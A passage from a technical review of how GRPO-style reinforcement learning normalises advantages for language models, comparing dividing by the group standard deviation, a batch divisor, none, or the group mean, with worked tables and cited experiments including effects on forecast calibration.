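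Some published shares of unanimous groups are calculated from the formula rather than counted. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) estimates 85% this way at the worst point of training. Such estimates can be far off if the formula is applied to the average success rate instead of each prompt's own rate. Suppose a policy solves half of its prompts 5% of the time and the other half 95% of the time. The average is 50%, for which the formula gives fewer than 1% unanimous groups of eight, but about 66% would actually be unanimous. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) compares observed rates with the formula evaluated at the average reward, and for a similar reason it presents the difference only as a description. It also points out that an advantage of zero doesn't always mean an update of zero. If training includes a penalty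 for drifting from a reference model, the penalty still moves the policy when all the rewards are equal.

### What a real run measured

Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) come closest to directly measuring how dividing by the standard deviation affects easy and hard prompts, in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, on 1,023 MATH problems with eight answers per group, using five random seeds. They focused on hard prompts that earlier researchers had called "unlearnable" because the model sometimes solved them but hardly improved. In the new runs, the model improved on these prompts at about a third of the rate for prompts labelled "learnable" and a ninth of the rate for those labelled "easy".

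Chakma and colleagues found that the division amplifies updates more on hard prompts than on easy ones, which contradicts one possible explanation, that it suppresses updates on hard prompts. In mixed groups, the factor by which the division multiplies each advantage, 1/spread, averaged 2.84 on hard prompts and 2.43 on easy ones, a difference of 17%. The size of this difference is limited because, for eight answers with 1-or-0 rewards, the factor ranges only from 2.00 in an evenly split group to 3.02 in the most lopsided mixed one.

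The number of usable steps differed far more. In training that made 12 passes through the problems, a hard prompt produced a mixed group 2.14 times on average, a learnable one 3.13 times and an easy one 5.26 times. The hard prompts had a 17% larger factor, but the easy ones had about two and a half times as many usable steps. Having fewer usable steps doesn't fully explain the slow progress, because 35 of the 156 prompts in this part of the analysis had at least as many as the average learnable prompt and still improved slowly.

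Two features of the labels limit what these numbers can show about difficulty in general:

- The "easy" prompts were not easy at the start. In the sample that Chakma and colleagues used to study gradients, the untrained policy solved the median easy prompt in 65 of 200 attempts and the median hard one in 8. The comparison is therefore between hard and fairly medium prompts, and it says little about those the policy almost always solves.
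- The hard set leaves out prompts that never earned a reward during training. These gave no usable steps at all, so a sample of all hard prompts would have averaged fewer than 2.14. They weren't all impossible, either. The model solved 116 of the 218 excluded prompts at least once when given 128 further attempts.

### Over-weighted, under-credited or neglected

Published accounts of how GRPO treats hard prompts seem to conflict. Liu and colleagues, who proposed Dr. GRPO, say that dividing by the standard deviation gives hard prompts too much weight. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) likewise reports that GRPO amplifies lone successes relative to successes in evenly split groups. But Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that successes on hard prompts get too little credit, and according to *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, GRPO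 concentrates on medium-difficulty prompts and undertrains hard ones.

These claims are about different quantities, which turn out to be closely related. Let $\bar\sigma$ be the average spread of a prompt's groups, counting unanimous groups as zero. With the division,

$$\text{average advantage of a success} = \frac{\bar\sigma}{p}, \qquad \text{average total of absolute advantages} = 2G\,\bar\sigma, \qquad \text{difficulty weight} = \frac{\bar\sigma}{p(1-p)}.$$

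Without the division, the average squared spread replaces $\bar\sigma$ in all three. Each entry in the table is the value for a hard prompt (1% success rate) divided by the value for a medium prompt (50%).

| Quantity | Undivided, G = 8 | Divided, G = 8 | Divided, very large group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advantage of a success | 1.98 | 2.78 | 9.95 |
| Total of absolute advantages | 0.040 | 0.056 | 0.199 |
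| Difficulty weight | 1.00 | 1.41 | 5.03 |

Whether hard prompts get more weight than medium ones depends on the row of the table. An individual success on the hard prompt gets 2.78 times as much advantage as one on the medium prompt, and *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* makes this kind of comparison. Much of that ratio remains without dividing by the standard deviation. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* measures the total of absolute advantages, which is about an eighteenth as large for the hard prompt as for the medium one. That paper's formula uses the success rate observed in the group, so it compares one mixed group with another. The imbalance in the table is much greater because the table includes the unanimous groups. The objection from Liu and colleagues concerns the difficulty weight, which counts a percentage point gained on the hard prompt 1.41 times as much as one gained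 on the medium prompt.

Dividing by the standard deviation has the same effect in every row. It raises the hard prompt's value relative to the medium prompt's by a factor of 1.41 in groups of eight and 5.03 in very large groups. Without the division, the hard prompt's total in groups of eight would fall from about an eighteenth of the medium prompt's to about a twenty-fifth.

Yang and colleagues make a different comparison, between the advantage an answer gets in a small group and the one it would get if the trainer knew the true success rate. With the division, this ideal advantage for a success is

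$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}},$$

or 9.95 at a success rate of 1%. A group of eight can't come close to that, because no advantage in it can exceed the 2.65 of a lone success. About 92% of the groups on this prompt contain no success at all. In the others, the average for a success is 2.58, since a second success occasionally turns up and lowers the advantage of both. A success on this prompt therefore receives 26% of its ideal advantage, compared with 93% for a success on a prompt at 50%.

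The shortfall arises because a group of eight that contains a success has a success rate of at least 12.5%. Mixed groups average 13%, although the true rate is 1%, so a success looks much less exceptional than it is. Mixed groups still move the policy more than three times as far as a very large group would, but only about one group in 13 is mixed, which is too few to make up the shortfall.

Yang and colleagues mostly analyse advantages without dividing by the standard deviation, where the problem is milder than their title suggests. At a success rate of 1%, the ideal advantage of a success is 0.99 and the average in groups of eight is 0.87, a shortfall of one eighth. If unanimous groups are included, an answer's average advantage is seven eighths of the ideal on every prompt, for both successes and failures, so a higher learning rate corrects the shortfall. A bias that varies with difficulty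 appears when unanimous groups are excluded, which is the case Yang and colleagues' theorems cover. They also note that the average error over all groups is zero. The shortfall changes the balance between prompts only when advantages are divided by the standard deviation.

Their empirical check is less decisive than the algebra. They took prompts that Qwen3-4B-Base, another model from Alibaba, had answered correctly exactly once in eight attempts, and sampled 128 new answers to each. If the small groups had made these prompts look too easy, fewer than 16 of the 128 answers should have been correct. That happened for 24 of 50 prompts from MATH and 15 of 50 from a second data set. The other prompts, more than half in both cases, were at least as easy as the group of eight had suggested. This result is compatible with the theory, because the theory starts from a prompt's true success rate, while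 the check selects prompts by their results in one group. But it means a trainer who sees a lone success can't tell whether it got too little credit. Chakma and colleagues met the same noise when they used success rates to pick out hard prompts. They estimated that two selections based on eight attempts per prompt would share only 63% of the prompts that appear in either.

Whether 2.58 is too little also depends on whether 9.95 is the right amount. That number comes from GRPO's large-group limit, and a trainer who wants the highest average reward has no reason to aim for it. That trainer would want the prompts at 1% and 50% to have the same difficulty weight. In groups of eight, the 1% prompt already has 1.41 times as much weight as the 50% prompt, even though its successes get less credit than they would in the large-group limit.

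At a success rate of 99%, a lone failure in a group of eight gets an advantage of −2.65 instead of the ideal −9.95, which is consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that such failures are penalised too little. The total of absolute advantages and the difficulty weight are the same at 99% as at 1%, but the average advantage of a success is 0.03 at 99% and 2.58 at 1%.

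## Training with a different divisor, or none

A trainer can adjust how much weight hard prompts get relative to medium ones by choosing what to divide the advantages by. Researchers have trained models with no divisor, with one divisor for a whole batch of prompts, and with the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. Using no divisor or a single one for the batch gives every prompt in the batch the same difficulty weight. Dividing by the group's mean reward gives hard prompts the most weight and easy prompts the least.

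### Dr. GRPO removed two terms at once

Liu and colleagues argue for Dr. GRPO on the grounds that, if the aim is the highest average reward, the update should follow the gradient of the average reward, without dividing by the standard deviation or the answer's length. They acknowledge that reinforcement learning often divides advantages by a standard deviation, but trainers typically compute it over a whole batch, which scales all questions alike. GRPO computes it separately for each question, so questions whose rewards are almost all 1 or almost all 0 get a larger weight. They call this a question-level difficulty bias.

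Liu and colleagues' experiments don't measure the effect of this bias alone, because Dr. GRPO also drops the division by answer length. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH questions with both algorithms and tested the results on five mathematics benchmarks. With GRPO, answers kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped rising. This didn't happen with Dr. GRPO, and its incorrect answers on the benchmarks were much shorter. A comparison on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model had similar results. These are the effects expected from removing the division by length, and Liu and colleagues describe accuracy as maintained, not improved. Their best-known result, 43.3% on AIME 2024 with a 7-billion-parameter model, also depends on their choice of base model, prompt template and training questions.

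Later evidence also points to the length term. *Magistral* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from Mistral, compared dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by that of a larger batch, and not dividing. Answer length grew by about the same amount in all three cases.

### Small experiments on the division

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, separated the effects of the length term and the division by the standard deviation. The study trained OLMo-2, an open model with 1 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Each variant trained for 80 steps with eight answers per group and two random seeds. One variant replaced only the length term with a constant, and another, Dr. GRPO, also removed the division by the standard deviation.

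Dr. GRPO reached accuracies of 0.529 and 0.544 on 1,024 held-out questions, using two seeds. Standard GRPO reached 0.526 in its single reference run. On the seed they shared, Dr. GRPO answered about three more questions correctly. Dropping the division by the standard deviation may have contributed to Dr. GRPO's lead, because the variant that changed only the length term did not beat the reference on both seeds. But two runs of the same variant differed by up to 0.018, as much as Dr. GRPO's larger lead.

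A test with a larger model gave the opposite result. In *GPG*, Chu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using a plain policy-gradient update without clipping or a reference model. The average score over five mathematics benchmarks was 43.9% without dividing by the standard deviation and 45.3% with it. Standard GRPO scored 43.7%, as did Dr. GRPO when they ran its published code.

The 1.4-point advantage depends on very few questions. On AMC23, a benchmark of 40 competition problems, the score rose from 52.5% to 60.0%, which is three more problems solved. The average across the other four benchmarks fell from 41.8% to 41.7%.

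Chu and colleagues also suggest that dividing by the spread helps for a reason that has little to do with difficulty: it enlarges the update, which partly offsets the effect of unanimous groups. These groups contribute nothing to the update but still count in the average over the batch, so they dilute it. To correct for this without dividing by the spread, Chu and colleagues multiplied the update by B/(B − M), where B is the number of answers in the batch and M is the number in unanimous groups. This factor ranged from 1.5 to 4 during training and raised the average score to 47.8%. It is the same for every prompt in a batch, so it changes the size of the step but not the balance between easy and hard prompts.

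The largest reported gain from dropping the division comes from a different kind of task, in which a model gives a confidence score with each answer. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to do this on PopQA, a set of factual questions. They measured how well the stated confidence matched the model's consistency when it answered the same question repeatedly. A perfect match scores 1, and random confidence scores would get 0.5. The untrained model averaged 0.60 across ten data sets. Training raised this to 0.72 with the division and 0.78 without it.

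The gain of 0.06 is hard to generalize to tasks with a checker. The reward was a weighted sum of five components, including accuracy, format and the match between stated and measured confidence, so it could take many values. Rewards within a group could therefore differ only slightly, and dividing by their standard deviation could magnify trivial differences between answers. With rewards of 1 or 0 and eight answers, the standard deviation of a mixed group is at least 0.33. The comparison also uses only one score for each setting. In a related experiment, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues changed only the wording of the system prompt, and the score varied between 0.63 and 0.72.

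### One divisor for the whole batch

Many trainers still divide by a standard deviation but compute it over the whole batch. *REINFORCE++* (2025) takes both the mean and the standard deviation from all the answers in a batch, for example 1,024 answers to 256 prompts. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a two-step version that subtracts each group's mean, then divides by a standard deviation computed over the batch.

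The two-step version treats easy and hard prompts the way Dr. GRPO does. Every prompt in the batch has the same divisor, so the difficulty weight is the same for all of them. The divisor only changes the step size from one batch to the next, and an optimiser such as Adam removes much of that effect. Adam divides each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes, so, as Hou notes, multiplying all gradients by the same number leaves its updates unchanged. Because the average changes gradually, Adam cancels a slow drift in the divisor but not a sudden jump.

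The largest published comparison found little difference between the options. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study training choices. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with 48 prompts per batch and 16 answers per prompt. In their first round of comparisons, which used 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours per run, dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by the batch's and not dividing all performed similarly. They chose the batch version for their final recipe because they considered it theoretically sound and found it marginally better.

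Other choices in the same study had much larger effects. For example, computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling on the pass rate from 0.52 to 0.61. Khatri and colleagues place the division among the choices that mainly affect how quickly a run approaches its ceiling.

*Magistral* also reports no significant difference in evaluation performance among its three options. Mistral chose the batch-level version too, because of earlier warnings that dividing within each group gives too much weight to easy and hard questions.

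A large difference would have been surprising in these experiments, because with 16 answers per group, the success-failure gap under GRPO is only about twice as large when a single answer succeeds or fails as when half succeed. Khatri and colleagues also tracked the average pass rate over 1,000 held-out problems, which could hide a real effect if a gain on hard problems came with an equal loss on medium ones.

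*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Alibaba and several universities, found that after subtracting the group's mean, dividing by the batch's standard deviation worked clearly better than dividing by the group's. The researchers trained the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-Base on an easy and a hard set of 5,000 problems each, with eight answers per prompt. They reported the result as learning curves on six mathematics benchmarks.

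In a separate experiment, they stopped dividing by the standard deviation. This made training more stable and accurate on the easy problems and made little difference on the hard ones. They attribute this to the policy soon answering almost all the easy problems correctly, which shrinks the standard deviation, so that dividing by it makes the updates too large.

This experiment removed division by the batch's standard deviation, so it is not evidence against GRPO's division by the group's. The two divisors behave differently as accuracy rises. If 95% of the answers in a batch are correct, the batch's standard deviation is 0.22, and dividing by it multiplies the advantages by 4.6. GRPO's factor for a group of eight never exceeds 3.02. The batch's divisor is smaller than the group's whenever accuracy over the batch is above 87.5% or below 12.5%. *Tricks or Traps?* attributes the success of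 the batch-level divisor to smaller updates, but on an easy set that the policy has nearly mastered, this divisor can make updates larger.

### The case for dividing by the spread

The traditional argument for normalising advantages is that it keeps updates stable. In a mixed group of eight, the squares of GRPO's advantages add up to 8. Without division by the standard deviation, they add up to 2 in an evenly split group and 0.875 in a group with one success. The division therefore keeps any one kind of mixed group from dominating the noise in the update.

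*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more specific defence, based on how far a trainer can safely move the policy in one step. A gradient describes the slope at the policy's current position. If the slope changes quickly as the parameters move (high curvature), a long step can overshoot. A standard rule is to make the step size inversely proportional to the curvature.

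The curvature of a prompt's success rate depends on the success rate itself. In the toy policy, the success rate is an S-shaped function of the log-odds, and the curve flattens out near 0 and 1. Ge and colleagues prove a general version for a simplified policy in which each question has exactly one correct answer. The curvature of the success rate p is at most

$$4X^2\,p(1-p),$$

where X measures the size of the features that the policy uses. Taken alone, this would suggest dividing by the variance, p(1 − p). But the curvature can increase while the policy is taking the step. Within the distance that a step can cover, Ge and colleagues bound it by

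$$\tfrac{5}{2}X^2\sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

This limit is proportional to the spread, so a step size inversely proportional to the spread is safe on every prompt. With the step sizes in their proofs, the divided rule's multiplier on the gradient is 0.8 times the undivided rule's for a prompt with a 50% success rate, and 1.8 times for a prompt with a 5% success rate. So the benefit in their theory doesn't come from a higher learning rate on all prompts.

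The proofs guarantee faster convergence for GRPO if 2.5 times the average spread is below 1. In a training run with a 7-billion-parameter model, this product fell below 1 early and ended at 0.47.

The guarantee depends on assumptions that hold only partly in practice. It compares upper limits on training time, which need not match actual training times. In the toy policy, for instance, the curvature is zero at a success rate of 50%, where the first limit is highest, although the curvature rises away from that point. Ge and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.41 between reward variance and a stand-in for curvature in a real model. The proof also assumes that updating on one prompt does not affect the others. In a real run, gradients for different prompts were nearly independent at the start but became less and less so as training continued.

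Their experiments give the strongest evidence in favour of the division. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K with eight answers per group and compared dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, with dividing by the batch's and not dividing. Accuracy on the training problems was similar under all three rules for the first 100 iterations. By iteration 300, GRPO was ahead of the undivided rule by about 3 percentage points on easy prompts and 7 on hard ones. The gap then narrowed but persisted until the run ended at iteration 500.

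With a 7-billion-parameter model, the result depended on the training set. When Ge and colleagues trained on the harder MATH problems and tested on AMC problems, GRPO again finished first and the undivided rule last, in a single-seed run. When they trained on a set that the model could already largely solve, the differences between the three rules were within the normal variation across three seeds. They expected this, because the division can only help while the prompts that still produce mixed groups differ in spread. Given that condition, the 7-point gain on hard prompts is surprisingly large, because the spread in mixed groups of eight ranges only from 0.33 to 0.50.

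Ge and colleagues propose a variant, IS-GRPO, that avoids the assumption that prompts don't interfere with each other. It selects prompts in proportion to their spread and divides each update by the spread. On the largely solved training set, it slightly outperformed the undivided rule, most visibly early in training. The two operations cancel in the average update, because a prompt with half the spread of another is selected half as often but gets twice the multiplier. In the theoretical version, the average update therefore follows the gradient of the plain success rate, as in Dr. GRPO. IS-GRPO's small lead supports spending fewer samples on prompts the policy has already solved and adapting the step size to each prompt, but not giving very easy and very hard prompts more weight overall.

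This defence is about the speed of training, so it is compatible with Davis and Recht's point that all these objectives share the same best policy if the model is flexible enough. They accept that the choice of objective may affect how training proceeds, and they show how to build a rule for almost any preference between easy and hard prompts. If a trainer wants the difficulty weight to follow some smooth function w(p), the trainer can set the success-failure gap to w(s/(G − 1)) for an answer with s correct siblings. As the group grows, the average update approaches the desired one.

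### Dividing by the mean

A further option is to divide each answer's distance from the group mean by the mean itself. Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, propose this rule under the name MaxRL. In a group with k correct answers,

$$A_{\text{success}} = \frac{1-k/G}{k/G} = \frac{G-k}{k}, \qquad A_{\text{failure}} = \frac{-k/G}{k/G} = -1.$$

An alternative rule divides by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation, and skips the group if all the answers fail. With rewards of 0 or 1 and a group of eight, a lone success gets an advantage of 7, and each of seven successes gets 0.14. The ratio between them is 49, compared with 7 under GRPO. Every failure in a mixed group gets an advantage of −1, so a rare failure on an easy prompt gets no extra penalty.

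The next table gives the advantages and gaps for an answer in a group of eight, with GRPO's gap for comparison.

| Correct siblings | If the answer succeeds | If it fails | Gap, divided by mean | Gap, divided by spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.00 | 0 | 7.00 | 2.65 |
| 1 | 3.00 | −1 | 4.00 | 2.11 |
| 2 | 1.67 | −1 | 2.67 | 1.87 |
| 3 | 1.00 | −1 | 2.00 | 1.77 |
| 4 | 0.60 | −1 | 1.60 | 1.77 |
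| 5 | 0.33 | −1 | 1.33 | 1.87 |
| 6 | 0.14 | −1 | 1.14 | 2.11 |
| 7 | 0 | −1 | 1.00 | 2.65 |

The gap falls steadily from 7 to 1 when the divisor is the mean, but under GRPO it falls and then rises. The next table gives the resulting difficulty weights relative to the weight of a prompt with a 50% success rate, also for groups of eight.

| Success rate | Undivided | Divided by spread | Divided by mean |
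|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.00 | 1.41 | 3.42 |
| 10% | 1.00 | 1.25 | 2.63 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.56 |
| 99% | 1.00 | 1.41 | 0.51 |

An earlier example compared a gain of three percentage points on a prompt with a 5% success rate to a gain of five points on a prompt with a 50% success rate. In groups of eight, both GRPO and the undivided rule give more weight to the second gain. Dividing by the mean gives the first nearly twice as much weight as the second, because 3 × 6.03 is 18.1 and 5 × 1.98 is 9.9.

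### The logarithm and rejection sampling

In very large groups, MaxRL's difficulty weight becomes 1/p, which is the slope of log p, so the rule maximises the average logarithm of the success rate. Because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, this also maximises the chance that the policy solves every prompt with one attempt at each. The undivided rule maximises the expected number of prompts solved. A policy that almost always fails on one prompt can still have a high expected number, but it has almost no chance of solving them all.

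Tajwar and colleagues connect the logarithm to repeated attempts. Let pass@k be the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. Then

$$\nabla_\theta \log p \;=\; \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k}\,\nabla_\theta\,\text{pass@}k.$$

The undivided rule keeps only the first term, the success rate of a single attempt. A finite group can cover only the first part of the sum. Tajwar and colleagues prove that averaging the log-probability gradients of the correct answers, and making no update if there are none, covers exactly the first G terms. Larger groups therefore change the objective as well as reducing noise. Their practical version also subtracts the group mean and skips groups in which every answer fails. This costs one term, so its difficulty weight is

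$$\frac{1-(1-p)^{G-1}}{p},$$

which never exceeds 7 for a group of eight.

Averaging over only the correct answers is an older technique called rejection sampling. The model writes several answers, the trainer discards the wrong ones, and the model learns from the rest. Davis and Recht also show that rejection sampling approximates the logarithm. To get the exact logarithm, the trainer can keep sampling until the model has produced a fixed number of correct answers. For a prompt with a 5% success rate, this takes 20 attempts per correct answer on average.

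Researchers disagree about whether the logarithm should have special status. Tajwar and colleagues call it the principled objective, because classifiers and language models normally learn by maximising the log-probability of the right output. Davis and Recht accept this reading only if a prompt has a single correct answer. A mathematics problem usually has a vast number of acceptable solutions, and Davis and Recht find no rigorous justification for the logarithm in that case. Tajwar and colleagues treat "correct" as the observed outcome, whatever the solution looks like. This makes the likelihood well defined, but it doesn't justify caring more about solving every prompt than about solving as many as possible.

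### How MaxRL performs

In the clearest demonstration, Tajwar and colleagues trained a standard network to classify ImageNet pictures, with a reward of 1 for the right label and 0 otherwise. In this setting they could also maximise the log-probability of the right label directly. Given enough samples per picture, MaxRL closely followed the direct method. The undivided rule made almost no progress from its low initial success rate, even with 1,024 samples per picture.

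Tajwar and colleagues next trained a small network, with about 3 million parameters, on a million different mazes. They trained it for 9,000 steps and varied the number of attempts per maze from 4 to 128. MaxRL with 4 attempts did better than the undivided rule with 128, and MaxRL with 16 did better than GRPO with 128. Both results held whether they scored the network on one attempt or on as many as 2,048.

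A language model with 360 million parameters was trained on GSM8K for up to 50 epochs. GRPO and the undivided rule reached their best single-attempt accuracy after about 10 epochs. MaxRL improved more slowly at first, but it overtook them after about 30 epochs and reached a higher peak. When allowed many attempts, the models trained with GRPO and the undivided rule also did much worse than the untrained model, while the MaxRL model did better than the untrained model for much of the run.

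The largest experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, about 50,000 mathematics problems and 16 answers per group. After 1,000 steps, MaxRL's single-attempt accuracy was similar to or better than GRPO's on all four benchmarks. The difference was larger with repeated attempts. With a perfect checker to pick out any correct answer, MaxRL matched GRPO's success rate using 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples. In seven of eight comparisons, MaxRL did better over many attempts than both GRPO and the starting model.

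The use of pass@k as the measure partly explains the size of these gains. The logarithm is a weighted sum of pass@k over different values of k, so a rule that increases it should do well on pass@k. Single-attempt results are more relevant to a user who takes the model's first answer, and on those the advantage over GRPO was smaller in the larger language models.

Other researchers have found no clear benefit. Hou tested dividing by the mean on the 1-billion-parameter model, and it did not beat standard GRPO on both seeds. In *ANCORA*, Yang (2026) divides by the mean to train a 3-billion-parameter model to write programs with machine-checkable proofs of correctness. Early runs showed no large or consistent difference from dividing by the spread, though these were not a controlled comparison. Yang kept the mean because it gives the intended weighting. These results don't contradict the maze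 experiment, since 80 training steps may be too few to show a difference that took 30 epochs to appear on GSM8K.

Dividing by the mean also loses a benefit of GRPO, which is that the noise is even across prompts. In a group of eight answers, the squared advantages add up to 56 if one answer succeeds and 1.14 if seven do. On hard prompts, the update therefore depends heavily on single successful answers, whether or not their reasoning was sound.

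The experiments also don't show why MaxRL beats GRPO where it does. Switching from GRPO to MaxRL in groups of eight raises the weight of a prompt with a 1% success rate from 1.41 to 3.42 times that of a medium prompt, and lowers the weight of a prompt with a 99% success rate from 1.41 to 0.51. The gains could come from putting more weight on hard prompts, less weight on prompts that the policy almost always solves, or both. Testing a rule that changes the weight at only one end would separate these explanations, and Davis and Recht's recipe shows how to construct one.

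## Graded rewards and the overconfident forecaster

With rewards of 1 or 0 and eight answers per group, dividing by the spread multiplies the advantages by at most 3.02. Graded rewards, which can take values in between, remove this limit. A group of two answers with rewards of 0.50 and 0.51 has a spread of 0.005, so the division multiplies their advantages by 200. The better answer gets +1 and the worse one −1, as if their rewards had been 1 and 0. Without the division, the advantages would be ±0.005 for rewards of 0.50 and 0.51, and ±0.5 for rewards of 1 and 0.

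In larger groups, the advantages keep the relative distances between rewards but still lose their scale. Four answers with rewards of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 get advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 would give the same four advantages. The update is equally strong whether the best answer was far better than the worst or barely better.

### Small penalties in groups of correct answers

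Trainers often subtract a small penalty from the reward of long answers. Suppose all eight answers in a group are correct and one loses 0.01 for its length. Without the penalty, every answer would have an advantage of zero, so the group would have no effect on training. With the penalty, the standard deviation is 0.0033, so the longer answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get 0.38 each. A wrong answer among seven correct ones would get the same −2.65. If the trainer doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the longer answer gets about −0.009, a hundredth of what a wrong answer would get.

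The same penalty has almost no effect if one of the other answers is wrong. The standard deviation is then 0.33, and after scaling, the longer correct answer is only 0.03 below the other correct ones, compared with 3.02 in the all-correct group. The penalty's effect is therefore about a hundred times as large when all eight answers are correct. All-correct groups become more common as training goes on, so a growing part of the update can go to shortening answers.

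*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes a related problem with the sign of the advantage. If 15 of 16 answers are correct, the group mean is so high that a correct answer of above-average length can score below it, and training then makes that answer less likely. The paper describes keeping every good answer's advantage positive in such groups as intractable. It instead chooses the strength of the length penalty to meet a weaker condition, that a top-scoring answer of average length should not get a negative advantage. Dropping the division by the standard deviation would keep the advantages in proportion to the penalty, but it would not change their signs, which come from subtracting the mean.

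Magnified differences can accompany a breakdown in training, but they don't always cause one. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to recommend films, books and music in reply to Reddit requests that several people had answered. One reward was the fraction of these people who named the recommended title. If only one of eight lists scores at a given position, its advantage there is about 2.65 whether one person in 40 named the title or all 40 did.

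A Llama model with 3 billion parameters broke down under this reward after about 850 steps. Its KL divergence, which measures drift from the reference model, rose from 0.6 to 47. A Qwen model with 2 billion parameters trained normally under the same reward and did about as well as with 1-or-0 rewards. The Qwen run also controlled list length, so the breakdown may have required both magnified differences and uncontrolled length. Li, Jiang and colleagues regard the magnification as a worst case, and the Qwen model did better with division by the group's spread than with division by the batch's.

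### Training a model to state probabilities

In forecasting, the size of a reward difference matters more. A model states the probability of an event, and the trainer scores the forecast once the outcome is known. Under a *proper scoring rule*, the honest probability gets the highest score on average. One such rule, the log score, is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. Another, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower Brier scores are better, so trainers use the negative as the reward.

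In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) tested whether models trained this way learn to make calibrated forecasts. They used the log score as the reward and compared GRPO, GRPO without division by the standard deviation, PPO, and RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other answers to the same question and also doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

The first task simulated 10,000 questions in 20 categories. Each category had its own true rate of "yes" answers, drawn at random between 0 and 1. The "language model" was a table of adjustable numbers that produced a single token, a probability between 0.01 and 0.99.

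The second task used a real model, Qwen3-4B, and data from an experiment in which biologists turned down about 2,000 genes one at a time. The model had to state the probability that turning down a given gene would strongly affect a particular pattern of activity in the cell. It trained for 16 passes through the data with four answers per prompt, and the test used genes it had not seen.

The calibration error in the table is the average distance between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. Accuracy is the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%.

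| Algorithm | Calibration error, simulation | Calibration error, genes | Accuracy, simulation | Accuracy, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

GRPO's forecasts were far too confident. In the simulation they went to 0.99 for every category with a true rate above 0.5 and to 0.01 for those below it. Removing the division by the standard deviation fixed this in both tasks. A trainer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem, because accuracy hardly differed between the algorithms. A forecast of 0.99 is on the same side of 0.5 as one of 0.80, so both count as the same prediction when accuracy is measured.

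The gene result may understate GRPO's best performance during training, because Bereket and Leskovec picked the checkpoint with the best validation reward for the other three algorithms and used the same checkpoint for GRPO, although GRPO's validation reward had started falling early. They also ruled out clipping as the cause of GRPO's poor calibration. In the simulation, GRPO's calibration error was 0.239 both with one update per batch and no clipping and with ten updates and very tight clipping.

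### Why the division pushes forecasts towards certainty

Take an event with a true probability of 0.8 and a group of two forecasts, 0.79 and 0.81, scored on the same outcome. The higher forecast's Brier score is better by 0.008 if the event happens and worse by 0.032 if it doesn't. The table gives the advantage of the higher forecast.

| Outcome | Probability | Undivided | Divided |
|---|---|---|---|
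| The event happens | 0.8 | +0.004 | +1 |
| The event doesn't happen | 0.2 | −0.016 | −1 |
| Average | | 0 | +0.6 |

Without division by the standard deviation, upward pushes are four times as frequent as downward pushes but a quarter of the size, so they cancel on average. The division makes all pushes the same size, so the average push is upward, at 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of that size.

In a group of two, this holds however extreme the higher forecast is. If the two forecasts are 0.81 and 0.99, the second is much less honest, and its average advantage is −0.018 without division by the standard deviation but still +0.6 with it.

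In a larger group, the forecasts' distances from one another also matter. When the forecasts lie close together around some value c, a small rise in the forecast changes the negative Brier score by 2(1 − c) times the rise if the event happens, and by −2c times the rise if it doesn't. The spread of the rewards is proportional to the same factors, so the division removes them and leaves only their signs. A forecast that lies z standard deviations above the group's average forecast then has an expected advantage of about

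$$0.8\,z - 0.2\,z = 0.6\,z.$$

The honest forecast does not appear in this formula. For a general true probability p, the factor is 2p − 1, which is positive when p is above one half and negative when p is below it. This is why the simulated forecasts split at 0.5 and moved to the two ends of the range.

The bias depends on all forecasts in a group being scored against the same outcome. The spread of rewards is then small when the event happens and large when it doesn't, so dividing by the standard deviation shrinks the penalty for overconfidence more than the gain. If each forecast in a large group were scored against its own independent draw of the event, every group would contain both outcomes, and the same divisor would apply to the small gains and the large losses.

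Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, derive which forecast the update favours in a large group. Write $\sigma_1$ for the spread of the rewards if the event happens and $\sigma_0$ for the spread if it doesn't. Leaving out the small constant in the denominator, the favoured forecast $\tilde p$ satisfies

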